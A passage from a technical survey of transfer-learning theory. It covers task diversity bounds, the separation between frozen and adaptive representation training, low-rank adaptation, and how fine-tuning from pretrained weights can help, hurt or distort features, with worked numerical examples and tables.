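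Now suppose that one of 100 source tasks depends only on the third feature, while the other 99 use only the first two, equally on average. The mean squared weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, so ν = 0.01. If φ̂ has learned the first two features exactly but leaves 10% of the third feature's variance unexplained, its average source error is only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A target that uses only the third feature has an error of 0.1, a hundred times as much. The error is 0.064 for the head (0.6, 0, 0.8) and zero for (0.6, 0.8, 0).

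So some targets can still transfer well when ν is small. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) shows that, for linear heads and under some regularity assumptions, a representation that is perfect on the source tasks is guaranteed to be perfect on a target only if the target head is a linear combination of the source heads. In the case where ν is zero, the target head (0.6, 0.8, 0) can meet this condition, but (0.6, 0, 0.8) cannot. For general heads, the target must be a function of the source predictions.

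Source accuracy is also a poor guide to transfer in trained networks. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) compared pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network in each pair learned only the source task, while the other also learned to predict a label chosen to capture distinctions that later tasks might need. In nine matched pairs, source performance differed by only 0.0036 on average, but the network with the extra objective scored 0.17 higher on new tasks with few labels.

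On new tasks of the anticipated kind, the gain was again 0.17 with few labels but only 0.024 with the full target data, and the confidence interval for the smaller figure includes zero. The extra objective seems to have reduced estimation error by making the information easier for a head to learn from a few examples. It probably preserved little information that the other network had lost. Meng and colleagues also prove that adding tasks to the set a representation must serve never reduces the distinctions it must preserve. An engineer can therefore judge diversity only relative to a set of intended targets.

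### When the assumptions fail

**A shared representation exists.** Baxter and Maurer et al. compare φ̂ with the best representation for the environment, however poor that is. Du et al. and Tripuraneni et al. assume that one φ* fits every task exactly. This is always true if k is large enough, because each task's own predictor can serve as a feature. But with one feature per task, k is about T, and the source term kd/(n_S·T) becomes d/n_S, the rate for learning each source task separately. The substantive assumption is that far fewer than T features are enough. Tasks often share features only approximately, and then more source data may stop helping.

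**The source inputs cover the target inputs.** Poor coverage multiplies the penalty for poor diversity. With c = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, a source error of 0.001 means the target error can be as large as 1, which is the entire signal in the example above.

For nonlinear features, comparing the variances of the source and target inputs is not enough to predict transfer. Suppose the source inputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability and the target inputs are standard Gaussian, so both have mean zero and variance one. The features x and x³ are identical on the source inputs, so the source loss is the same whichever one the network learns. If it learns x³ and the target label is x, the best linear head on the frozen feature leaves 40% of the label's variance unexplained.

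The bound assumes that the class Φ contains the true representation. If the best representation in Φ still has an average source error e, more source data cannot push S(φ̂) below e, and the bound on the target error stays above e/ν. With ν = 0.01, a source error of 0.001, which would be easy to miss, allows a target error of 0.1 that more source data cannot remove. A larger class may remove the misfit, but it raises C(Φ) and so requires more source samples. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* gives a bound that allows for the best possible fit being imperfect on both source and target.

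The theorems assume that training finds the network with the lowest possible training loss. Du and colleagues cite results showing that gradient descent from a random start finds this network when the representation is linear and the weights are penalized. For two-layer ReLU networks, the guarantee they cite may require an exponentially wide network. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee.

This assumption matters less than it seems. The definition of diversity covers every φ′ in the class, however training found it, so a low average excess risk on fresh source data is enough. That risk is hard to measure when ν is small. With Gaussian noise of variance one, estimating a mean squared error to within 0.001 (one standard error) takes about two million test samples, and the engineer also has to know the noise variance to the same accuracy.

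### Very few samples per source task

Du and colleagues require n_S to be well above d, so each source task has enough data for ordinary regression on its own. The term √(C(F)/n_S)/ν in Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound also makes a small n_S seem unworkable. In the linear case, this apparent limit comes from fitting a separate head to each task.

Two samples per task can be enough if there are many tasks. Let the inputs be uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, and let task t have the weight vector θ_t = Bw_t, where the columns of B are perpendicular and have length one. For one sample, the product y·x has mean θ_t, although any single value is extremely noisy. Multiplying the column y₁x₁ from one sample by the row y₂x₂ᵀ from an independent sample gives a d × d matrix with mean θ_tθ_tᵀ. The average of these matrices over all tasks approaches

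B(AᵀA/T)Bᵀ.

If ν is positive, the eigenvectors of this matrix with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space as the columns of B. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is ν, so ν determines how much noise the method can tolerate. For inputs without heavy tails, and with signal and noise of variance one, about d/ν² tasks are enough to estimate the representation, up to constants and logarithms, even with only two samples per task, too few to learn any task on its own. With d = 1000 and ν = 0.1, the best possible value for ten features, d/ν² is 100,000 tasks.

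### Pretraining on generated tasks

Much pretraining uses tasks generated from unlabeled inputs, for instance by hiding part of an input and training the network to predict it. The idea predates today's large models, since Maurer and colleagues credit Ando and Zhang (2005) with creating artificial tasks of this kind. Generated tasks need no manual labeling, so T and n_S can be very large, but the tasks may still not be diverse enough for a given target.

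*LingSante-Pulse* (2026) makes this condition explicit for physiological signals. The generated tasks come from three families of measurements: convolutions of the waveform, spectral analysis at several resolutions, and autocorrelation, which detects rhythm. For a given set of inputs, K_gen is the average of ddᵀ over generated tasks, where d is here the column of labels that a task assigns to those inputs. K_down is the same average over the later, downstream tasks. The coverage condition is

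K_down ⪯ C·K_gen,

which means that no weighted combination of the labels has a mean square more than C times as large under the downstream tasks as under the generated ones. A lower error on the generated tasks then tightens an upper bound on the downstream error, and a smaller C gives a better bound.

The reason is easiest to see when predictions are linear in the example labels. Each prediction error is then a weighted combination of the labels, so its mean square can be at most C times as large downstream.

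C serves the same purpose as 1/ν but is specific to particular targets. In the three-feature example with mean squared weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the smallest C for the target (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.36/0.495 + 0.64/0.01, or about 65, whereas 1/ν is 100. A source error of 0.001 therefore limits the target error to 0.065, close to the 0.064 in the example. But computing C requires downstream labels, which are scarce. A task that depends on a detail with little influence on any generated measurement has a large C, and more unlabelled data of the same kind would not lower it.

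*Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025) gives similar results for conditional diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise step by step, guided by a condition such as a caption. When the source tasks are diverse, transfer removes the need to learn the representation from target data. This helps most when there are few target samples compared with source samples and tasks.

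The end-to-end theorem can also apply when an engineer fine-tunes a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, on several related tasks before freezing it. Φ is then the set of networks that this fine-tuning can reach from the pretrained weights. If the engineer trains only a small correction to the weights, C(Φ) may be far smaller than for training from scratch, so choosing φ̂ well takes fewer samples. But the smaller class is also less likely to contain a representation that fits the target. And if the fine-tuning tasks all use the same few features, ν can be close to zero for a target that needs other features, even when the pretraining was broad.

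## When training for a frozen representation gains nothing: the separation from adaptive training

The transfer bounds of Du and colleagues and Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that one representation fits every task exactly, which becomes less plausible as the number of tasks grows. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, studied tasks that share a representation only approximately. They constructed a family of tasks on which the usual source training, even with unlimited source data, gives the target learner no better worst-case rate than learning from target data alone.

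### Two ways to train on the source tasks

In their model, each source task t has its own representation φ_t and a linear head w_t, and every φ_t lies within a distance δ₀ of some common φ. The distance is between the weights of the two representations. Let L_t(w, φ) be the average training loss on the n_S samples of task t. The two procedures they compare are

FrozenRep: min over φ of the average over t of [min over w_t of L_t(w_t, φ)],

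AdaptRep: min over φ of the average over t of [min over w_t and φ_t, with ‖φ_t − φ‖ ≤ δ₀, of L_t(w_t, φ_t)].

FrozenRep, the procedure that Du and colleagues and Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse, requires all source tasks to use the same φ. The name describes only source training, so the engineer may still change φ on the target task. AdaptRep looks for a φ that each source task can turn into a good representation with a small change, and the target learner then makes a similar change. It is related to MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps on a new task work well. If δ₀ is zero, FrozenRep and AdaptRep have the same objective.

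With a linear representation φ(x) = Bᵀx, the weight vector of a task is (B + Δ_t)w_t = Bw_t + δ_t. The first part lies in the shared k-dimensional subspace. The second part, the residue δ_t, may point in any of the d directions, but its length is at most about δ₀ because the heads have length about one. (In this section, δ is always a residue and never a failure probability.)

### A small residue with a large effect

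The size of δ_t limits how much the weights differ between tasks, but the effect on the predictions also depends on the variance of the inputs. Chua and colleagues exploit this by giving k inputs a variance of 1 and the other d − k inputs a small variance ε. The inputs are independent and Gaussian. The weights of each task are

θ = Bw/√(2ε) + δ,

where the k columns of B are perpendicular, have length one and involve only the low-variance inputs. The head w and the residue δ are random vectors of length one, and δ involves only the k high-variance inputs.

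Let d = 1000, k = 10, ε = k/d = 0.01 and σ² = 1. The shared part of θ has length 1/√0.02, or about 7.1, and the residue has length 1. But the shared part acts on inputs of variance 0.01, so it contributes 0.01 · 50 = 1/2 to the variance of the output, while the residue contributes 1.

FrozenRep can keep only ten features, and with unlimited source data it keeps the ten that explain the most output variance, averaged over tasks. Each of the ten shared directions explains 0.05 on average and each high-variance input explains 0.1, so FrozenRep keeps the high-variance inputs and discards all ten shared directions. Chua and colleagues prove that this happens for every B of the kind described.

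These features are "incorrect", as they put it, only for a learner who will adapt them. For a linear probe they are the best ten features, because they leave out half a unit of variance, while the shared features leave out a full unit. The table gives the excess risk on a target task with w and δ of length one. The linear-head columns use the earlier exact formula for Gaussian inputs. The column for training all 1000 weights uses the standard approximation for ridge regression, with the best penalty on the low-variance weights and no knowledge of B.

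| n_T | High-variance features, linear head | High-variance features, then all weights trained | Shared features, linear head | Both sets (20 features), linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.531 | 0.46 | 1.041 | 0.042 |
| 2,000 | 0.508 | 0.29 | 1.010 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.503 | 0.16 | 1.004 | 0.004 |
| 50,000 | 0.500 | 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.0004 |

A linear head on the high-variance features soon reaches its error floor of 0.5. Training all the weights removes this floor, but the learner then has to find the shared directions from target data alone.

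### What the lower bound says

Chua and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the target inputs, every method that starts from the FrozenRep features has a worst-case excess risk of at least a constant times

σ²d/n_T.

Ordinary regression on the target data achieves this rate with no source data at all. The proof has three steps:

1. FrozenRep returns the same subspace whatever B is, so its output contains no information about B.
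2. The target learner therefore faces ordinary regression. Any θ whose high-variance part has length at most 1 and whose low-variance part has length at most 1/√(2ε) is a possible target, because some B fits it.
3. This set contains 2^d weight vectors whose predictions differ from one another by a root-mean-square amount of order σ√(d/n_T). Fano's inequality, a standard result on telling many hypotheses apart, shows that n_T noisy samples cannot reliably identify the right one.

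Fano's inequality gives a constant of only a few thousandths. The table suggests the real difference is much larger, since the learner without knowledge of B has an excess risk of about 0.16 at 5,000 samples.

Step 1 also implies that the learner gained nothing from the source-task labels beyond what it could have learned from unlabelled inputs. The ten selected features are the ten inputs with the largest variance, which principal component analysis would find without labels.

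The bound also covers methods that fine-tune φ on the target task. Their estimate has the form B̂ŵ + δ̂, where B̂ spans the FrozenRep subspace and δ̂ can be any vector computed from the target data. Chua and colleagues say the theorem covers the target-time fine-tuning in iMAML, a variant of MAML. The problem therefore comes from forcing all source tasks to use one φ, and later fine-tuning does not fix it. The theorem does not prove that a linear probe always loses to fine-tuning, and in the last column of the table, a linear head beats every method that lacks the shared features.

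The bound is also only for the worst B and θ, which an adversary chooses after the learner has fixed a method. It requires n_T to be well above d, where ordinary regression already works tolerably, but most engineers freeze representations because they have far fewer samples than that. With 500 samples in the example, the FrozenRep features still reduce the excess risk to 0.53, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero.

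### How AdaptRep avoids the problem

AdaptRep lets each source task fit its own residue, so φ no longer has to account for the residues and can keep the shared directions. Let tr Σ be the total variance of the inputs and λ the largest variance in any direction. Up to constants and logarithms, Chua and colleagues bound the excess risk on the target by the smaller of σ²d/n_T and

k·r_S + σ²k/n_T + σδ₀√(tr Σ/n_T),

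where r_S is the error on the source tasks,

r_S = σ²kd/(n_S·T) + σδ₀√(λkd/(n_S·T)) + σ²k/n_S + σδ₀√(tr Σ/n_S).

(A third, intermediate rate also applies in some cases.) The source and target samples per task both have to be well above d.

The last term of the target bound is the error from fitting the residue. It depends on the total variance of the inputs rather than their dimension, and in the hard case tr Σ is 19.9 although d is 1000. With 5,000 target samples and δ₀ = 1, this term is about 0.063 and σ²k/n_T is 0.002, compared with 0.2 for σ²d/n_T. Learning the shared part this way would add a large error because its weights are seven times as long, but AdaptRep has already learned its directions from the source tasks.

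For the hard case, Chua and colleagues treat k as a constant and assume that n_S·T is at least of order d², that n_S is at least n_T, and that n_T is proportional to d. The AdaptRep bound then simplifies to

min(σ/√n_T, σ²d/n_T).

As d and n_T grow together, the first expression goes to zero while the FrozenRep lower bound stays constant. For a fixed d, the advantage disappears once n_T is large enough. In the example, the error term for fitting the residue equals σ²d/n_T at about 50,000 target samples, and beyond that the guarantee for AdaptRep is no better than that for ordinary regression.

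Treating k as constant also hides a large factor. The term k·σδ₀√(tr Σ/n_S) does not shrink as the number of tasks grows, because each source task has its own residue to be fitted. With k = 10 and 10,000 samples per source task, the term is about 0.45, nearly the floor of the linear probe. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 800,000 samples per task. For low average error over random targets, rather than low worst-case error, the factor k drops out and about 8,000 samples per task are enough.

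### Twice as many features would also solve it

The comparison gives both procedures the same number of features, k. But every θ in the hard case lies in the 2k-dimensional space spanned by the shared directions and the high-variance inputs. With 2k features and unlimited source data, FrozenRep finds exactly this space, so its representation error is zero. The last column of the table shows this case, with an excess risk of 0.004 at 5,000 samples, well below the leading terms of the AdaptRep bound.

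The same repair works more generally. Suppose the residues contribute output variance V_r, spread evenly over m directions, and the shared part contributes V_s, spread evenly over k other directions. FrozenRep with k features drops shared directions only if V_r/m is larger than V_s/k, which means m < k·V_r/V_s. A representation with k + m features then contains both parts. In the hard case V_r/V_s is 2, so k + m is always less than 3k. Residues can therefore make FrozenRep drop shared directions only if they are confined to few directions or have a very large effect on the output.

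An engineer could notice the problem on held-out source data, where going from 10 to 20 features would lower the error by half a unit. With trained networks, source data may not reveal the problem. Meng and colleagues found that networks with nearly equal source performance can differ widely on new tasks with few labels.

### The ReLU version and the simulation

Chua and colleagues extend the separation to a two-layer ReLU network. Since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, a pair of ReLU neurons can reproduce any linear feature, so 2k neurons can represent the k shared features. They study the same linear tasks in such a network, in a limit where the output depends linearly on small changes to the weights. The FrozenRep lower bound is again of order σ²d/n_T. With unlimited source data, AdaptRep's error on the target inputs is of order σ²/n_T + σ/√n_T for constant k. The targets are still linear functions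 of x, so the separation arises from the same mechanism as in the linear case.

The simulation uses the linear hard case with k = 2 and σ = 2. The dimension d grows in proportion to n_T, and both procedures receive 1,000 source tasks with 10d samples each. Because the source objectives are non-convex, Chua and colleagues ran each procedure from ten random starts and reported the run with the best worst-case target performance. They then averaged the excess risk over 1,000 draws of the target data.

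AdaptRep found the shared subspace and FrozenRep did not, as the theory predicts. AdaptRep had a much lower excess risk on the worst-case target, and the gap widened as n_T and d grew. The experiment confirms that the effect appears with finite source data and an ordinary optimiser. The tasks were designed to produce the effect, so the experiment does not show how often natural tasks behave this way.

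### Optimization, estimation and representation error

For general losses and networks, Chua and colleagues divide the excess risk after fine-tuning into three parts. Let C be the set of changes to φ and the head the target learner may make.

- **Optimization error** is the amount by which the solution that gradient descent finds falls short of the best fit to the target samples within C.
- **Estimation error** is the amount by which this best fit falls short of the best predictor within C, because the samples are finite.
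- **Representation error** is the amount by which the best predictor within C falls short of the true one.

Representation error is defined as it is for a frozen φ, except that predictors may now also use slightly changed versions of φ. Enlarging C can only lower this error, but it also raises the bounds on the other two parts. If φ cannot change, the three-part split reduces to the one for a linear probe.

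Earlier analyses could ignore optimization error because training only the head is a convex problem, but training φ as well is not. Chua and colleagues bound this error by

βR² + R√((L² + β²R²)/s),

up to a constant, where R is the largest change in C, β limits the curvature of the network's output as a function of its weights, L limits the slope and s is the number of gradient steps. The first term remains however long training runs. In the linear and two-layer cases, they make it small by starting from paired features whose heads cancel, scaling up the output and allowing only tiny weight changes, which makes the network almost linear in its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning with larger changes falls outside this guarantee. For the source stage, they simply assume that the optimiser finds the minimum.

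The estimation error is of order R/√n_T in most settings. The representation error depends on the source data through a version of task diversity that averages over targets. One part of this error comes from learning the common φ and shrinks like 1/√(n_S·T). The other comes from the adjustments to individual source tasks and shrinks like 1/√n_S.

Logistic regression, where the loss suits yes/no labels, gives a concrete case. For heads of length at most r and n_S ≥ n_T, the average excess risk over targets is at most a constant times

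(1/p)·[r√(k/n_T) + δ₀√(tr Σ/n_T) + r√(kd/(n_S·T))]

with probability 1 − p. Only the middle term comes from adapting φ. The factor 1/p is 20 at 95% confidence, because the proof uses Markov's inequality, a crude bound on how often a quantity far exceeds its average.

### Inputs with similar variance in every direction

The hard case arises only when the inputs have very unequal variances. If all inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, tr Σ equals d, and the error bound for fitting the residue becomes σδ₀√(d/n_T). This is the geometric mean of δ₀² and σ²d/n_T, so it can never be lower than both. Here δ₀² is the most error that a learner can add by freezing the shared features and ignoring the residue, and σ²d/n_T is the rate of ordinary regression. With δ₀ = 0.3, d = 1000, σ² = 1 and n_T = 5,000, ignoring the residue adds an error of at most 0.09, ordinary regression has an error of about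 0.2, and the bound for fitting the residue is 0.13.

Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, showed that no method can do better than these two options in such a setting. Each task has its own k-dimensional subspace, and the sine of the largest angle between the target's subspace and any source subspace is at most h. The inputs have a variance between two positive constants in every direction. For constant noise, every method that uses the source and target data has, on some target and with probability at least one tenth, an excess risk of at least a constant times

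min(kd/(n_S·T) + h², d/n_T) + k/n_T.

Even with unlimited source data, the error still includes the smaller of h² and d/n_T. With d = 1000, similar source tasks therefore help only if h is below roughly 0.45 when n_T = 5,000, and below about 0.045 when n_T = 500,000.

A simple method from Tian and colleagues reaches this rate when the source tasks have no outliers and are sufficiently well balanced, and n_S is at least of order n_T. It estimates one central subspace from the source tasks, fits a head on it with the target data, and then refits all d weights with a penalty on the distance from the first solution. The penalty keeps the weights close to that solution if the central subspace suits the target, and otherwise the target data move them away from it. When n_T is well above d, the method's error is at most a constant factor larger than that of ordinary regression. Unlike AdaptRep,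 it doesn't require the similarity of the tasks as an input.

The target may also be less typical than the source tasks, so *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) measures the target's distance from the central representation separately from the distances among the source tasks.

The separation does not apply when tasks share a representation exactly, because there is no residue to fit. For that case, *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) cites a lower bound of order kd/(n_S·T), and *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) derives sharp rates for recovering the shared subspace when some of its directions are more prominent than others.

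### Meta-learning that adapts only the head

Meta-learning methods train a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly, but not all of them differ from FrozenRep. Wang, Zhao and Li (2021), in *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, point out that methods which refit only the last layer for each source task minimise the same objective as ordinary joint training with one head per task, up to a penalty on the heads. They also prove that for very wide networks, the two give similar predictions on new tasks. In their experiments on few-shot image classification, joint training matched MetaOptNet, a leading last-layer method at the time, and was about ten times as fast on the larger datasets.

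*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) suggests that the distinction mattered little on such benchmarks. It reports that freezing every layer except the head during MAML's adaptation step caused almost no loss of accuracy on a small-image benchmark with one labelled example per class, even early in training. The classes in that benchmark come from one collection of photographs, so the tasks probably needed little change to φ. For linear tasks with an exactly shared representation, *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (2022) explains why adapting only the head, as the MAML variant ANIL does, can be enough. When the source tasks are diverse, their adapted heads point in different directions, and the resulting gradients improve φ in all k directions.

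### The same problem with low-rank adaptation

Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, found a related separation for LoRA. In their linear model, task t has d outputs and the weight matrix A + U_tU_tᵀ, where A is common to all tasks and U_t has k columns. Standard retraining fits a single matrix to all T tasks, with no separate heads, so the baseline is not FrozenRep. With unlimited data, the fitted matrix is

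A + (1/T)·(U₁U₁ᵀ + … + U_TU_Tᵀ).

If the columns of all the U_t are linearly independent, this differs from A by a matrix of rank kT. Fitting a new task exactly then requires a correction of rank k(T + 1), which is 88 instead of 8 when k = 8 and T = 10. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) cites an upper bound of order √(rd/n) for a randomised form of LoRA with rank r. By that bound, a rank-88 correction needs eleven times as many target samples as a rank-8 correction for the same guarantee.

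The alternative gives each source task its own low-rank correction during retraining, as AdaptRep does with φ. Block and colleagues prove that with three or more tasks, the only solution with zero excess loss recovers A exactly, and a rank-k correction is then enough for any new task. Three tasks suffice whatever k is, whereas the linear results for shared representations need at least k tasks. With three or more tasks the objective can have poor local minima, but these almost never appeared in the experiments.

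Block and colleagues conclude that retraining on more tasks makes the standard method worse. This is true of the rank of the mismatch but not necessarily of its size. If the columns are perpendicular and have length one, a rank-k correction after standard retraining leaves a total squared error of k/T in the matrix, which falls as tasks are added. An engineer who can tolerate a small error may therefore lose little by using standard retraining.

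They also retrained RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, on conversations from ten personas and then adapted it to ten new ones. The task was to choose the true continuation of a conversation from 20 candidates. Including rank-8 corrections in retraining gave higher accuracy than standard retraining followed by LoRA. The source tasks had only about 117 training samples each, whereas the theory assumes unlimited data.

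How long such an advantage lasts depends on the amount of target data. *Neural Operators for Multi-Task Control and Adaptation* (2026) compared the two approaches on quadrotor control, using networks that map a task description to a control policy. After one to five gradient steps of fine-tuning, networks trained for adaptation had lower error than a conventionally pretrained network, particularly with only one or five demonstrations. With more data and more steps, the conventional network caught up and eventually had the lowest error.

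## What adapting the whole network costs, and the options in between

Full fine-tuning changes φ, so the error floor of the frozen features no longer applies. But it must then learn every weight in the network from the target samples, and with fewer samples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. The starting point determines which of these settings gradient descent finds. The pretrained weights therefore still affect the result, most strongly on inputs unlike the target training data, and their effect can help or hurt.

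### Starting from the source weights

The simplest case is a single linear layer that predicts θ·x and starts from θ_S, the weights of a source task. The target is θ_T·x, without noise for now. The gradient of the squared error on one example is a multiple of that example's input, so gradient descent can change θ only within the subspace that the n_T training inputs span. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, build on a known consequence. If n_T < d and the training error reaches zero, the final weights are

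P∥θ_T + P⊥θ_S,

where P∥ projects onto the span of the training inputs and P⊥ onto the directions perpendicular to it. The network learns the target exactly in the directions it has seen and keeps the source weights in all others.

For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the average excess risk is (1 − γ)‖θ_T − θ_S‖², where γ = n_T/d. Training from zero would leave (1 − γ)‖θ_T‖², so pretraining helps only if θ_T is closer to θ_S than to zero. When both vectors have length one and inner product ρ, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2ρ, so pretraining helps only if ρ exceeds one half. Label noise of variance σ² adds σ²γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as n_T approaches d.

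If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the distance between θ_S and θ_T predicts the risk after fine-tuning poorly. A difference along low-variance directions does less harm than one along high-variance directions, but takes more samples to correct. Shachaf and colleagues tested this with d = 1000, where 50 directions had variance 1.5 and the rest 0.3, using two source tasks equally far from the target. With very few samples, the source that differed in the low-variance directions gave the lower risk. With more samples, the other source did better, and its risk fell to zero well before n_T reached d. On pairs of digit-recognition tasks with ten target samples, their covariance-based bound explained 86% of the variation in fine-tuned accuracy, compared with 69% for the plain distance. With 30 samples, the bound explained 69% and the distance 62%.

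### Overlap, depth and negative transfer

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, compare fine-tuning with a linear probe and with training from scratch in a linear network of several layers. The network starts from very small weights and learns one source task from unlimited data. Its hidden features then collapse to the single feature θ_S·x, so a probe has k = 1 and an error floor of 1 − ρ². For target weights of length one, the expected excess risks are

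- **linear probe:** 1 − ρ² + (σ² + 1 − ρ²)/(n_T − 2);
- **training from scratch:** 1 − γ + σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1;
- **fine-tuning:** the risk from scratch plus (1 − γ)(1 − 2ρ) if γ < 1, and the same as from scratch if γ > 1.

The fine-tuning formula agrees with the one-layer result. The table gives values for all three at d = 1000 and σ = 0.2, the noise level Tahir and colleagues used in their simulations.

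| n_T | From scratch | Probe, ρ = 0.9 | Fine-tuned, ρ = 0.9 | Probe, ρ = 0.3 | Fine-tuned, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.904 | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.920 | 1.264 |
| 500 | 0.540 | 0.190 | 0.140 | 0.912 | 0.740 |
| 900 | 0.460 | 0.190 | 0.380 | 0.911 | 0.500 |
| 2,000 | 0.040 | 0.190 | 0.040 | 0.910 | 0.040 |

Negative transfer means that a pretrained model ends up worse than one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning causes it when ρ is below one half and there are fewer samples than input dimensions, as in the last column. With more samples than input dimensions, only one weight vector minimises the training error and gradient descent reaches it from any start, so pretraining neither helps nor harms. The probe keeps its error floor however many samples it has, so without noise it does worse than training from scratch once n_T/d exceeds ρ².

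With ρ = 0.9, fine-tuning does worse with 900 samples than with 500. It has to estimate a weight in every direction the samples span, so it has the same noise peak near n_T = d as ordinary least squares. The probe estimates one weight, and the noise barely affects it. Tahir and colleagues point out that regularization would remove the corresponding peak for training from scratch.

Depth matters when the source and target weights differ in length. In a network with L layers, Shachaf and colleagues prove that fine-tuning multiplies the retained part P⊥θ_S by

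(‖θ_final‖/‖θ_S‖)^((L−1)/L),

where θ_final is the weight vector that the whole network ends up computing. If θ_T = 2θ_S, a single layer keeps weights of half the right size in every unseen direction. In the limit of infinite depth, the factor is exactly 2, and one target sample is enough for zero risk. Noise also lengthens θ_final, so the fine-tuning formula above is only approximate for several layers with noisy labels, although the discrepancy is small at σ = 0.2.

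The collapse to one feature also explains why freezing can fail. Shachaf and colleagues prove that if the engineer freezes the first layer, or any number of early layers, of such a network, training the rest can produce only a multiple of θ_S. They suggest pretraining from larger initial weights or on several source tasks to preserve more features. Similarly, in Tahir and colleagues' simulations with ReLU networks, an intermediate amount of feature learning during pretraining eliminated negative transfer.

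### Four kinds of fine-tuning

The weights from before pretraining can thus affect what fine-tuning learns. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, using a diagonal linear network, in which each input j has its own path to the output. The weight β_j on that input is the product of a first-layer weight and a head weight, minus a second such product so that β_j can be negative. After pretraining, they reset all the head weights to a common size g, arrange the paths so that the network predicts zero, and train both layers on the target task until the training error is zero.

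Among all the weight vectors that fit the target data, gradient descent with tiny steps selects the one with the smallest total penalty Σ q_j(β_j), where

q_j(β) = (√k_j/4)·[1 − √(1 + u²) + u·arcsinh(u)], with u = 2β/√k_j,

√k_j = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (s_j/c)²)) + g².

Here s_j is the pretrained weight on input j, c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and λ, between −1 and 1, is positive if the first layer started with larger weights than the head. The penalty is about β²/(2√k_j) when √k_j is large compared with β, and nearly proportional to |β| when √k_j is small.

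For example, let c = 0.001, λ = 0 and g = 0. If pretraining gave an input the weight 3.16, √k_j is about 6.3, and a target weight of 1 on that input costs 0.08. If pretraining did not use the input, √k_j is 0.004 and the same weight costs 2.95, nearly forty times as much. Fine-tuning therefore explains the target data with pretrained inputs where it can. Other starting weights give different preferences:

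| Regime | Penalty | How to reach it | Suits target tasks that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning, independent of pretraining | Σ\|β_j\| | λ near −1, small g | a few inputs, old or new |
| Fixed features, dependent on pretraining | Σβ_j²/\|s_j\| | tiny c, λ near 1, small g | most of the pretrained inputs |
| Fixed features, independent of pretraining | Σβ_j² | very large c or g | many inputs, old or new |
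| Feature learning, dependent on pretraining | between the first two | small c and g, intermediate λ | a few of the pretrained inputs |

No setting fully achieves both preferences. Anguita and colleagues prove that a penalty proportional to |β_j|, which most strongly favours solutions with few inputs, cannot depend on the pretrained weights.

To predict the error on new data, they use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. It reduces the problem to two coupled equations, and their numerical solutions agree with simulations. Lowering λ increases the error if the target uses all the pretrained inputs, but reduces it if the target uses only a tenth of them. When there were too few pretraining data to determine the source weights, a negative λ can reduce the error even if the target uses all the pretrained inputs, because fine-tuning can then correct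 errors in those weights.

Anguita and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. As predicted, starting with smaller weights in the early layers improved the fine-tuned network. However, the individual scales did not rank consistently, and the researchers could not control how many features the two tasks shared.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

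In all these models, the network is tested on the same kind of inputs it was trained on. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies how it performs on other kinds. The paper's model has a linear representation φ(x) = Bᵀx and a linear head w. Pretraining has brought B close to a perfect matrix B*, and the target is y = w*·(B*ᵀx). The training inputs span only some of the d input directions, while the test inputs vary in all of them.

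For a training example x_i with prediction error r_i, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is 2r_i·x_i·wᵀ. The damage then follows in four steps:

1. The new head is random or zero, so the errors r_i are large even though the features are good.
2. Gradient descent reduces the errors by changing w and B together.
3. Each change to B is a multiple of some x_i, so φ changes for inputs along the training directions. An input perpendicular to all the training inputs keeps its old features.
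4. The head ends up matched to the changed features, and it gives wrong predictions when it receives the old ones.

A two-input example shows the size of the effect. Let y = x₁ + x₂, and let the pretrained network have one perfect feature, φ(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Every training example has x₂ = 0. If the head and the feature are fine-tuned at the same learning rate, w² − b₁² stays constant, where w is the head's weight and b₁ is the feature's weight on x₁. This determines the final predictor for any starting head. If the head's learning rate is s times as high, w²/s − b₁² stays constant instead.

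| Training method | Final predictor | Squared error at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | x₁ + x₂ | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | x₁ + 0.62x₂ | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at −1 | x₁ − 0.80x₂ | 3.24 |
| Head starts at 0 and learns 10 times as fast | x₁ + 0.87x₂ | 0.016 |
| Head starts at 0 and learns 100 times as fast | x₁ + 0.98x₂ | 0.0004 |

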